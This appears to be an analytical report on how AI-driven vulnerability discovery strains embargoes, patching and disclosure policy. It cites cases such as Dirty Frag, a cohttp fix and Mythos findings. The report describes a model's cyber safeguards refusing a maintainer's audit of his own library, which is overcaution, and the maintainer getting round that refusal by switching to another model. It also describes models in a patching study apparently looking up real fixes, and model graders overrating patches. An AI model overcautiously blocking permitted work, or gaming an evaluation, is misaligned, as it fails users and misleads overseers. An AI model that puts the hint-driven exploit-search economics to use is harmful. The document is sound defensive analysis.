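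On 7 May, Kim sent the details and a working exploit to linux-distros, a private mailing list for people who handle security at Linux distributions. Kim and the list members agreed on an embargo until 12 May, but Kim would publish the exploit at once if an outsider published one first. Attackers could read the first fix two days before the distributions' five-day head start began.

It lasted less than a day. Also on 7 May, a researcher who goes by SiCk published an exploit for the IPsec flaw under the name "Copy Fail 2: Electric Boogaloo". The maintainers on the private list then asked Kim to publish everything, who did so that day, before most distributions had a patch. AlmaLinux offered test kernels the same day and finished updates on 8 May. That night Daniel Tang (2026) listed six public code changes on the open mailing list oss-security and asked whether they were enough to fix the problem.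 The fix for the RxRPC flaw came on 10 May.

SiCk's exploit had used only the IPsec flaw, but Kim's document also described the RxRPC flaw, which still had no finished fix. Publishing both flaws did let administrators protect themselves by switching off the affected parts of the kernel, if they accepted breaking IPsec or the file system for anyone who used them.

SiCk and others then argued about who had broken the embargo. According to Kim's timeline, which john_strinlai quoted on the forum Hacker News, an unrelated third party broke it. SiCk replied on oss-security in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) that Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, had publicly remarked that Klassert's commit resembled an earlier flaw named Copy Fail, and that SiCk had then read the commit and built an exploit from it. SiCk also reported having spoken to nobody under the embargo and not knowing its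 end date. In iTNews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, SiCk adds that nobody can break an embargo they haven't agreed to, and that the discovery involved no AI. Another Hacker News user thought Linux itself had broken the embargo by publishing the fix.

Nobody can check what SiCk knew, but the exploit is consistent with the account. It used only the flaw that the public commit repaired, whereas someone with a leaked copy of Kim's report would have known about both flaws. Sam James (2026) of the Gentoo distribution accepted the account and thought it was important because it showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. SiCk hadn't broken any promise. Most of the secret had been public since 5 May, as the Hacker News user said, so an attacker could have done the same work without telling anyone.

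On 13 May, a group named v12-security published an exploit for Fragnesia, a related flaw. Kim traced the flaw to Klassert's fix of 5 May, which had accidentally opened a new attack path, but v12-security claimed that older kernels were affected too. Jan Schaumann (2026) asked on the list which account was right, and complained that the group had apparently put its code on GitHub without warning the kernel developers or the distributions. On 21 May, Kim (2026) reported that a fix for the other publicly known variants was in the networking tree.

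### Copy Fail and Meltdown

Copy Fail, the flaw that Spengler had in mind, belongs to the same family. The security firm Theori found it with an AI tool after about an hour of scanning and reported it on 23 March. The fix entered the main kernel on 1 April, and Theori disclosed the flaw on 29 April with a 732-byte script that took over several major distributions. Attackers could read the fix for four weeks before the announcement, though InfoQ mentions no attack or public exploit from those weeks. The major distributions began shipping the fix only after the disclosure, so keeping quiet about the flaw had left their users unprotected.

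Two days passed between Klassert's public fix and SiCk's exploit, compared with at least 28 for Copy Fail. The most likely reason is that Klassert's commit appeared six days after Copy Fail's disclosure, so an expert who had studied Copy Fail could recognize a similar flaw from the change alone. A silent fix is safer when the type of flaw is still unfamiliar, but AI models that find one flaw often find others like it.

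Kernel developers had a similar problem in late 2017 with Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. The fix, kernel page-table isolation, was too large to hide, so the developers posted it openly as a general security improvement and didn't mention Meltdown. Outsiders noticed that they were rushing in a big change that would slow computers down. On 26 December, the AMD engineer Tom Lendacky posted a small patch to exempt AMD's processors. His explanation of which kind of memory access those processors did not allow pointed toward the flaw. The companies involved had planned to disclose Meltdown on 9 January 2018 but had to disclose it on 3 January.

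### The cohttp fix and the rumor argument

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy had a more worrying experience with a path traversal flaw in cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. A web server should serve files only from certain folders, but a request containing an encoded form of the symbols for "go up one folder" could get past the library's check and reach other files.

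The bug's finder had used Claude Fable, and the report reached Madhavapeddy privately through the trading firm Jane Street. Madhavapeddy writes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that before studying the proposed patch closely, he asked his own AI agent to look for problems in how the affected code handled file paths. Fable's cyber safeguards blocked the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, carried it out and found several related flaws, and the agent built a working exploit against a local server in under a minute.

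Madhavapeddy then opened a public pull request with the fix so more people could review it. About ten minutes later, his website's logs showed requests containing encoded path traversals. He concluded that bots were monitoring public code repositories, and that attackers can now find a flaw from even a rumor of it.

The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the pull request caused the probes. Path traversal is an old attack, and automated scanners constantly try it on web servers indiscriminately. Madhavapeddy doesn't report how many such requests the site received on an ordinary day. Better evidence would be a sudden rise over earlier weeks, a detail in the requests that matched cohttp's particular mistake, or similar probes on other cohttp servers but not on unrelated ones. Watchers of this kind are possible, since Spaceraccoon runs one for $5 a week and Google has found an attacker's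 version.

The agent's result is firmer evidence, but the agent started with more than a rumor. Madhavapeddy told it which code to examine and what type of mistake to look for, which is about as much as an attacker learns from the title of a pull request. He also cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their official descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. The sample is small and the model is old, but the large difference shows how much a hint can help.

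PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, describes two cases from July. In one, researchers mentioned publicly that they had found a flaw in Fastjson, a widely used Java library, and other people had working exploits before the full write-up came out. In the other, outsiders reconstructed a WordPress flaw before its finders published their research.

Madhavapeddy considers three remedies, and the newsletter tl;dr sec summarizes the problem with each. GitHub lets maintainers prepare a fix in a temporary private copy, but the project's automated tests don't run there. Chrome can push each fix straight to its users, but the maintainers of a library like cohttp can't update the products that include it. Large cloud companies can block a known attack before it reaches their customers' servers, but open-source projects have no network on which to do this. Small maintainers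 are also at a disadvantage because Fable's safeguards stopped Madhavapeddy from examining his own library, while attackers could use DeepSeek, as he did.

### The dispute over embargoes

Maintainers had begun to question secrecy before Dirty Frag. On 28 April, the engineer Jeremy Stanley (2026) of the Open Infrastructure Foundation wrote to oss-security that he was tempted to treat every flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) agreed and warned that anyone who uses a cloud-hosted AI model to work on a secret flaw should assume that others know about it, because the provider's servers would be a very attractive target for attackers.

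Greg Dahlman disagreed with part of this, according to iTNews. Embargoes on such lists last at most 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a new model, so a flaw that one person discusses with a model will not turn up in its answers to others before the embargo ends. Dahlman thinks the real problem is that finding flaws has become much easier while fixing them hasn't, and that dropping embargoes won't change that. But two people who run similar models on the same code can both find the same flaw without any leak. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, said that different groups were already reporting the same flaws within the few days it took to merge a fix.

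The kernel developers have since changed their rules. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that anyone who finds a kernel flaw with the help of AI must now treat it as public from the start. This is because several researchers tend to find such a flaw within a single day, according to the kernel's documentation. The developer posts the fix openly, with a message that doesn't explain how to exploit the flaw, and privately sends the maintainers the code that triggers the flaw. Other flaws can stay private for about seven days.

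Under these rules, the normal procedure for AI-found flaws is the same as the first stage of Dirty Frag, with a public fix and a private exploit. The rules remove the embargo that came after the fix. In return, the fix goes through public tests and review as soon as it exists.

Curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, has instead started asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a slide deck by curl's lead developer, explains the pressure behind this change. AI-assisted reports used to be mostly nonsense, but many are now good, and several people often report the same flaw. Each report takes hours or days to assess, while the fix is usually quick.

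The security writer Josh Bressers defended curl's decision in *Dear Open Source Developers* (2026). His best argument is that secrecy takes time from the people who have to write the fix. Under an embargo, maintainers must track who may know what about each flaw, and they can't use their public code repository, test systems or reviewers. Large companies employ teams for this and still make mistakes, while volunteers do it unpaid for a growing number of reports. If secrecy delays a fix by two weeks and someone else would have found the flaw within one week, users would have been safer without the secrecy. Bressers admits that much of this is speculation, and that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers.

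Red Hat, which sells and supports a Linux distribution, still defends embargoes, typically of less than 30 days. It mainly argues that most users can't protect themselves until their supplier has a tested package. With an embargo, suppliers can prepare the package in advance and release it on the same day as the details. Without one, they learn about the flaw when attackers do, as almost happened with Dirty Frag. Emily Fox of Red Hat adds in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026) that the speed of AI doesn't remove the need for a process based on human trust.

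Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the programming language Go, takes a position close to Bressers's in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He argues that confidentiality matters much less now because attackers can use their own models to find flaws. The hard part for both attackers and defenders is telling real flaws from false ones.

If that is right, it's also a reason to keep some fixes secret. A public fix can help even attackers who could have found the flaw themselves. An attacker may have a model's list of a thousand possible flaws and no easy way to check them all. When a maintainer publishes a fix for one, the attacker learns that that flaw is probably real and worth the effort.

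Curl's compromise seems sensible because minor flaws are rarely worth an attacker's time, so keeping them secret burdens maintainers a lot and protects users very little. For a flaw like Dirty Frag, a few days of real secrecy would have been valuable, but the distributions needed to hear about it before the fix was public. A project that wants an embargo has to keep the fix itself private until the distributions' packages are ready. If it can't, it should warn the distributions no later than the day it posts the fix.

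## Software that is patched late or never

A well-run embargo gives users a tested package on the day the details come out. But the package protects only the machines that install it, and for many flaws nobody has written a fix.

### Glasswing's open-source findings

Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is the best public record of where findings get stuck. By 22 May 2026, six weeks after the launch, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 high or critical. Human experts had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic calculated that if the 62.4% share held for the rest, the scan had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

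Anthropic had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them.

An early count like this understates how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix, because those who received reports recently have had little time to act. Anthropic also misses some fixes, since maintainers often patch flaws without publishing an advisory and Anthropic then has to search the code for the change. But it conceded that the count was low partly because its reports were adding to the work of people who already had too much. The two-week average for patching a serious flaw makes patching look faster than it is, because it includes only flaws that have already been patched and so leaves out the slowest cases.

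The newest figures are from 2 November and cover all severities, so they belong next to the May figures for all severities.

| Stage | High or critical, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reports | 14% | 6% | 12% |

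The patched share doubled while the number of reports tripled. A steady flow of new reports keeps the share low even if maintainers eventually fix most flaws, so a better measure would be the share they patch within a set period, such as 90 days of a report. Even if all 629 fixes were for the 1,596 findings that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those after more than five months. That figure is a rough upper limit, because missed fixes and duplicate reports could raise the true share somewhat. A flaw counts as patched once maintainers release a fix, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it.

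Companies that own the code patch it much faster, because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to do the work. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox version, and customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. The newsletter Resilient Cyber adds that open-source maintainers also depend on other people to install their releases.

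Outsiders have been more critical of Anthropic's numbers. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic wanted people to trust data it wouldn't release. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed entries in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, and compares them with all 37,966 candidates. That comparison is too harsh, because most candidates have never reached a maintainer. The ledger hides most details until a finding's disclosure window closes, which probably explains why it lists fewer fixes than Anthropic's total of 629.

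VulnCheck also notes that entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and concludes that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. The rise is poor evidence for this conclusion, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings.

VulnCheck makes a stronger case that Anthropic is shifting work to maintainers. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October, sends findings to projects that sign up, without a person checking them first. Of 34 published reports about curl, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

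Attackers have used few of these flaws so far. VulnCheck linked 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic and knew of attacks on two. One of the two, in the publishing software Ghost, let a visitor without an account read a site's database. The low number is reassuring, although attacks often go unnoticed for a while and the count leaves out flaws that are still secret.

### How long installation takes

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before Mythos Preview, and attributes 31% of breaches to software flaws. It also measures how quickly organizations fix flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains. Organizations have the most reason to fix these flaws quickly because attackers have already used them. According to CyberScoop, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days,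 up from 32 a year earlier. The more than 13,000 organizations in the data had fully fixed 26% of the critical flaws on the list, down from 38%.

In the image-library example, the maintainers released the fix on day 31 of a 63-day window. An organization that needed 43 more days would finish patching on day 74, eleven days after the tool's public release.

The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with over a billion patching records, reports a median of only nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. The two medians seem to differ because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while Verizon measures the time to patch a flaw fully. A company that updates 990 of its 1,000 machines within nine days and the last ten on day 43 would fit both.

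Average patching speed can be misleading because attackers look for the machines that remain unpatched. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives Qualys's figures for flaws that stay open. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances were still open, compared with 27% the year before. About 9%, or 47 million instances, had no prospect of being closed soon. Organizations closed more instances than ever, but the total had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Qualys has a commercial interest in its advice to automate, since it sells tools for this problem, but the growth is large enough to explain the backlog.

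A single unpatched server may be enough to let an attacker into an organization, so even a small unpatched share matters. Suppose a company has 20 servers, each with a 90% chance of having the fix by the end of the first week. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 have it is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. The real odds are often better because servers often share an administrator and a schedule, but one can still be forgotten.

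Windows Autopatch takes seven days to reach 90% of devices, which is fast by these standards. Since May 2026 it has used hotpatching by default, which applies a fix to the running system without a restart. Microsoft's Chris_Tulip (2026), in *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default*, explains that administrators usually allow three to five days before they force a restart. Four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each reported reaching 90% in half their previous time, though Microsoft chose which companies to ask. In a fleet of 50,000, the remaining 10% is still 5,000 machines. Devices that don't meet the requirements for hotpatching still have to wait for a restart.

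Organizations that can't install every patch usually fix the most severe flaws first. In an interview for *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), Rocky Giglio of the consultancy Cloud Security Pros warns that attackers can now use AI to chain the remaining flaws together. Even a flaw that only reveals memory addresses can supply a missing step in the chain.

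### AI-written patches that miss the flaw

AI models could help overloaded maintainers by writing the fixes too, but an incomplete fix can be worse than none. Suppose the program that stores names in 64 bytes copies a name both when it receives a login message and when a user changes their name, but the patch adds a length check only for login messages. Anyone who reads the patch will think to look for other places that copy a name, while users who installed it believe they are safe.

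In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet studied this problem for 1Password, a maker of password managers. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws from spring 2026, including Copy Fail. Each fix required changes in several files, functions or code paths. The researchers varied how much the models could test their work and how complete and accurate the instructions were. The models made 6,480 attempts, but the researchers excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

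Only 26.0% of the remaining patches fixed the flaw without doing other damage, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Another 20.1% fixed it but changed something else, such as by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. More than a third of the successful patches were also fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often filtered out certain characters before they reached an unsafe component, when they should have replaced the component. An attacker who finds a character that the filter misses can still exploit the flaw.

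When the instructions gave a wrong cause or a wrong direction for the fix, the share of clean patches fell to 15%. This matters for maintainers who have an AI model write patches from AI-written reports, because an error in the report will probably end up in the patch.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the two models that wrote the patches also graded them. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) is an angry blog post that accuses the company of deceiving the public, but its best evidence comes from the study itself. The automated grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The kernel developers' first fix for Copy Fail contained a mistake that they corrected one commit later. The models repeated that mistake in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in only 24 of them. These grading errors made the models look better than they were,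 so 26% may well be too high for these six flaws.

The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that people would have done better, and the kernel developers had made the same mistake themselves. The researchers also chose flaws that were hard to fix. When the blogger giovannigatti tested five models on 20 real flaws, the best had a success rate of 50%. The blogger warned that the most dangerous patches passed every visible test but left the flaw intact. In 2025, Claude Code with a model from early that year correctly patched 33 of 63 flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) found steady progress on the same flaws a year later. Models newer than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would probably improve on 1Password's results too.

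Anthropic told 1Password that models now write patches faster than anyone can verify them, and that checks should run the code instead of only reading it. A sensible check is to attack the patched version again, using more routes than the one in the original vulnerability report, and then have someone who knows the code review the change before it becomes public.

### Systems that nobody can patch

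A product reaches its end of support when its maker stops looking for defects in it and releasing updates. CISA, FBI and NCSC's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) warns that state-backed hackers use unsupported edge devices to get into networks and stay there. Edge devices, such as routers, firewalls and VPN gateways, connect an organization's network to the internet, so attackers can reach them from anywhere. A flaw found after support ends stays open for as long as the device runs.

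Abandoned open-source projects have no official end of support, because the last maintainer may just stop answering. By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports. Most of the other 1,452 probably went to people who were busy, but outsiders can't tell a busy maintainer from one who has left.

Some flaws are in the hardware. In 2019, a researcher called axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the first code that an iPhone runs when it starts. That code is in read-only memory, so Apple couldn't fix it in the affected phones it had already sold, from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. The attacker must have the phone in hand, which limits the damage. Software can sometimes work around a hardware flaw, as the Linux kernel did with Meltdown, but the flaw remains in the processor.

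Owners of industrial and medical equipment may be unable to install a fix even when one exists. Xiao and colleagues list three common reasons: fixed maintenance periods, firmware that only the vendor can change, and guarantees that the system will stay running. A chemical plant may be able to restart a controller only during its yearly shutdown. A hospital usually has to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to test an operating-system update and, for some changes, obtain a new approval. A nine-week head start is too short for either to install many fixes, but it may be long enough to restrict who can connect to the equipment.

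### Old versions and copied code

Fixing a current product can put an older one in danger. Suppose the program with the 64-byte name is now at version 5. Its maker stopped supporting version 3 two years ago, but some factories still run it, and the function that reads names hasn't changed since version 2.

The maker finds the flaw with an AI model and releases version 5.1 with a length check. An attacker compares 5.0 with 5.1, sees the new check, and looks for the same function in version 3, which also lacks the check. The exploit for 5.0 may at first only crash version 3, because the two versions arrange their memory differently. The attacker has to adjust it, but old software often lacks newer defenses, so this can be easier than writing the original exploit. Until 5.1 came out, the factories running version 3 were safe only because no attacker knew about the flaw. Their owners may not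 realize this has changed, since makers often test only supported versions and leave the others out of the advisory.

Copied code causes the same problem across different products. Suppose a company that makes security cameras copied the image library from the earlier example into its firmware in 2021. When the library's maintainers publish their fix on day 31, the camera company has to notice it, add it to its own modified copy, test the result and release new firmware, which owners then have to install. An owner who doesn't know the camera contains the library has no reason to look for an update, while an attacker can search the firmware for recognizable pieces of the library's code. A software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, helps owners only if the maker listed the copied code.

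Many of the projects that Anthropic scans are libraries of this kind. One is wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw that let an attacker forge certificates that the library would accept, so a fake banking website could look genuine. wolfSSL's developers have patched the flaw, but each device maker that uses the library has to pass the fix on. Anthropic's list also includes a memory flaw in dnsmasq, a small program in many home routers, which their owners rarely update.

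Every fix that Glasswing produces can expose systems that will never receive it. Withholding fixes would be worse for most users, because current versions would stay vulnerable too, and attackers could find the flaws themselves once they have capable enough models.

### Choosing whether to warn

Someone who finds a flaw in unsupported software can keep quiet, warn some owners privately, warn everyone, or persuade someone to patch it anyway.

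Keeping a flaw secret protects device owners only until an attacker finds it independently. Let *q* be the chance that this happens before the devices go out of use, and let *a* be the share of owners who would protect themselves after a public warning. Without a warning, every owner is exposed with probability *q*. A warning that gives attackers enough information to exploit the flaw is certain to expose the owners who don't act, a share of 1 − *a*. Such a warning therefore leaves fewer owners exposed, on average, when *a* is greater than 1 − *q*. If *q* is 20%, more than 80% of owners would have to act, which is unlikely for old routers. If *q* is 90%, slightly more than 10% would be enough.

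This calculation is crude because it treats all devices as equally important and omits the head start that a warning without details may give owners. But it shows why AI models weaken the case for silence. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising as models improve. When a supported version has the same flaw, its patch will reveal the flaw anyway, so *q* is close to 1.

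A private warning about an unpatched flaw suits equipment with a few large owners, such as power companies, who can isolate it before anyone else learns of the flaw. It can't reach thousands of small businesses with the same old router, and news of the flaw would probably leak if that many people were told.

Anthropic's usual policy is to publish unpatched flaws eventually. If a maintainer hasn't responded within 15 days, the new policy calls for bringing in an outside coordinator and then publishing at the normal deadline. For an abandoned project, this may mean publishing a flaw that nobody has fixed. Anthropic can extend the deadline for unusually difficult repairs, and plans to agree on a separate timetable for critical infrastructure. On 16 November, it also gave maintainers whose software had serious, already overdue flaws another 30 days before it publishes the reports.

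The best outcome for unsupported software is that its maker agrees to release an exceptional patch. Microsoft released one for Windows XP in May 2017, after the WannaCry worm had started to spread and three years after support had ended. In 2019, before any known attack, it released another for BlueKeep, a flaw that could have allowed a similar worm. To produce such a patch, the maker needs the old source code, the tools to build it and someone who still understands it. Owners then have to install the patch, and most of the computers that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which already had one. Anyone can write a patch for an abandoned open-source project, but there may be no way to deliver it to users.

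If attackers can reach a flaw over the internet, the finder should usually ask for an exceptional patch first and set a date to warn the public if none arrives. Staying silent makes more sense when the flaw is in rare equipment and can be exploited only with physical access, especially if the owners couldn't do anything about it.

### Replacement, isolation and virtual patching

In February 2026, CISA issued a directive, BOD 26-02, ordering US civilian federal agencies to remove unsupported edge devices. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* gives the timetable. Agencies had to install available updates at once, unless doing so would disrupt essential functions, and had three months to list the affected devices. They have 12 months to replace devices whose support had already ended and 18 months to remove every unsupported device they identify.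 Within two years, they must have a process for spotting devices nearing the end of support. The directive also covers network equipment and services that contractors run for the agencies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate*. CISA doesn't fine agencies that miss a deadline, and can only urge other organizations to follow the same rules.

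Replacement is the only one of these measures that removes the flaw, but it is slow. The 18-month deadline falls in August 2027, and Anthropic expects many rivals to have caught up with Mythos Preview by then. A new device also helps only while its maker supports it, so the directive requires agencies to keep checking whether their devices are still supported.

Isolating a device leaves the flaw in place but limits who can reach it. A hospital can put an old scanner on a separate network connected only to the server that stores its images. An attacker on the internet then can't contact the scanner directly, but one who breaks into the image server still can. Isolation also tends to weaken over time, as when a technician opens a connection for remote maintenance and forgets to close it. It's a poor option for a router or VPN gateway, which has to connect directly to the internet to work.

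Virtual patching blocks an attack before it reaches the vulnerable program. For the program with the 64-byte name, a firewall could discard any message that gives a length above 64. An administrator can often add such a rule within minutes, without restarting or recertifying the machine behind the firewall. But the firewall can't read an encrypted message unless it has the key. The rule must also cover every form the attack can take, and it does nothing against an attacker already running a program on the machine. Attackers who get the rule can work out the flaw from it, much as they can from a patch.

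According to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026), Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, has shortened its kernel update cycle to two weeks and aims to offer a workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure. If no safe workaround exists, it will tell users and suggest general ways to make their systems harder to attack until the patch is ready.

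## What an announcement tells rivals and attackers

An announcement can alert attackers to flaws months before they are fixed, whereas a patch reveals a flaw only once a fix exists. The announcement may reveal that a capability exists, what it costs, which method works, which products have flaws and what kind of flaws they are. Rival developers benefit mostly from knowing about the capability, its cost and the method. An attacker who already has a decent model gains more from the name of a product or a type of flaw.

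### How a hint shortens a search

News that a capability exists affects whether anyone starts looking. Suppose a criminal group thinks a $20,000 search with AI models has a 10% chance of finding a flaw worth $100,000. The expected return is $10,000, so the group doesn't search. Then a developer announces that such searches keep succeeding, and the group raises its estimate to 50%. The expected return is now $50,000, so the search is worth paying for, even though the group's tools haven't changed.

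The group can use a published cost to judge how long to keep going. It might give up after spending $5,000 without a result, unless it knows that someone else needed $20,000. A published method helps it avoid trying designs that don't work.

Knowing the product and the type of flaw narrows an attacker's search. Suppose an attacker is looking for one flaw that could be in any of 50 products, each with 10,000 files. Scanning a file costs $1, the scanner raises one false alarm for every ten files, and a person needs an hour to check each alarm. The table gives the cost of a complete search.

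| What the attacker knows | Files to scan | Scanning cost | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the flaw exists | 500,000 | $500,000 | 50,000 |
| The product | 10,000 | $10,000 | 1,000 |
| The product and the component, which has 500 files | 500 | $500 | 50 |
| The product, the component and the type of flaw, which rules out four in five alarms | 500 | $500 | 10 |

The checking would take one person about 25 years without a hint, but it takes little more than a day with all three details. Madhavapeddy showed something similar with his own AI agents, which could find a flaw from a slight hint.

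The example overstates the value of hints in one respect, because most attackers will use any serious flaw they find. In a large program with many undiscovered flaws, they may not need a hint. Hints matter most for heavily tested software, where serious flaws are rare.

### The early disclosure of Mythos

On 26 March 2026, 12 days before the official launch, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible without a login. According to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026), the system that stored files for Anthropic's website made every upload public unless someone marked it private. Anthropic blamed human error and cut off public access after Fortune got in touch. A second Fortune article (2026) reported that one of the files was a draft blog post that named the new model Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals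 new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes another version of the draft that differed only in calling the model Capybara.

Anthropic then confirmed that early customers were testing a model with large gains in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity. Rivals and attackers therefore had 12 days' notice that the capability existed, but the reports didn't name a flawed product or give a method. Anthropic was about to announce the model anyway, so the mistake probably did defenders little harm. It also doesn't show that the secret findings were at risk, because the files came from the website's publishing system.

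The official report of 7 April revealed much more. Carlini and colleagues write that they instruct Mythos Preview with a paragraph that amounts to asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model works on an isolated machine where it can run the program and add debugging code, and a standard tool for detecting memory errors confirms the crashes. For software without public source code, the model first reconstructs the code from the compiled program, then checks suspected vulnerabilities against the original program.

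The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would find it. A rival planning a budget would learn more from the total cost of those runs, just under $20,000, or from the roughly $10,000 that Anthropic spent on several hundred runs against FFmpeg.

The report also describes failures. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel found memory flaws, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely, but Mythos Preview couldn't get past the kernel's other defenses to exploit them remotely. It did succeed with local attacks, in nearly a dozen cases by chaining two to four flaws together. Reporting failures is good scientific practice, but an attacker with a similar model could use these results to save money by skipping the remote attacks and starting with the chains.

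### Finding the showcased flaws with smaller models

Several security companies soon tried to find the same flaws with models that anyone could use. The best-known attempt came from AISLE, which sells AI security tools, and used a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that lets an outsider take over a file server. The flaw resembles the earlier example of the 64-byte name, because the sender chooses how much data the server copies into a 128-byte space.

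For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the function containing the FreeBSD flaw and explained where its input came from. All eight noticed the missing length check, including a small model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (pieces of words). Only one of the eight worked out the full chain of errors in the subtler OpenBSD flaw. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as suggesting that the model consider what happens when numbers wrap around. Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model.

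However, the models didn't have to find the right function, and finding it is most of the work. Fort acknowledged this and, after a reader objected, also tested several models on the patched function. Most of them still reported a flaw, and only one was right in all three of its runs. A model that calls everything vulnerable would pass the original test, so the eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence of skill than it first appeared.

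Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measures how much it helped to give models only the vulnerable function instead of the whole file. Semgrep, which also sells security tools, ran each of five models eight times on each flaw. Given the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in only 2 of 40 attempts on FreeBSD and 1 of 40 on OpenBSD. Given only the function, all three commercial models identified the FreeBSD flaw every time, though in varying detail. Semgrep's summary says that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints", which is true only if providing the function counts as such a hint.

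David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the right files for six flaws linked to Mythos. The models found the intended flaw in 6 of 54 attempts, and GPT-5.5 made five of the six finds. The models often settled early on a different, plausible problem in the same file. The paper credits the sixth find to Claude Opus 4.7, but the model ID in its methods belongs to an Opus model from May 2025, so the result is weak evidence about Opus 4.7.

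A third vendor did much better with whole files. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Claude Opus 4.6 found the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in all three attempts at each. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never the OpenBSD one. Both models also found a flaw in the cryptography library Botan but only partly explained the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

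| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The function, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Vidoc Security | The file, split into sections | 6 of 6 attempts | 3 of 6 attempts |
| David and Gervais | The whole file | 4 of 9 attempts | 0 of 9 attempts |
| Semgrep | The whole file | 2 of 40 attempts | 1 of 40 attempts |

Vidoc Security had the model divide each file into sections and assigned a separate agent to each one, 42 in total for the FreeBSD file. This probably explains why Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in Vidoc's test but missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. Scanning a file this way cost less than $30, so an attacker who knows which file contains a flaw has little need to know which function it is in.

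An attacker who knows only which product has the flaw has a harder problem. For *System Over Model*, Fort built a simple scanner and ran it on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. The article's experiments cost under $100 in total. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. Fort looked closely at the top 30 to 40 and found several real, unfixed bugs. The tests on the Mythos flaw used only the file that contained it. The scanner reads each file separately, so it would probably flag the same flaw in a full scan, but the attacker would have to notice it among hundreds of other findings.

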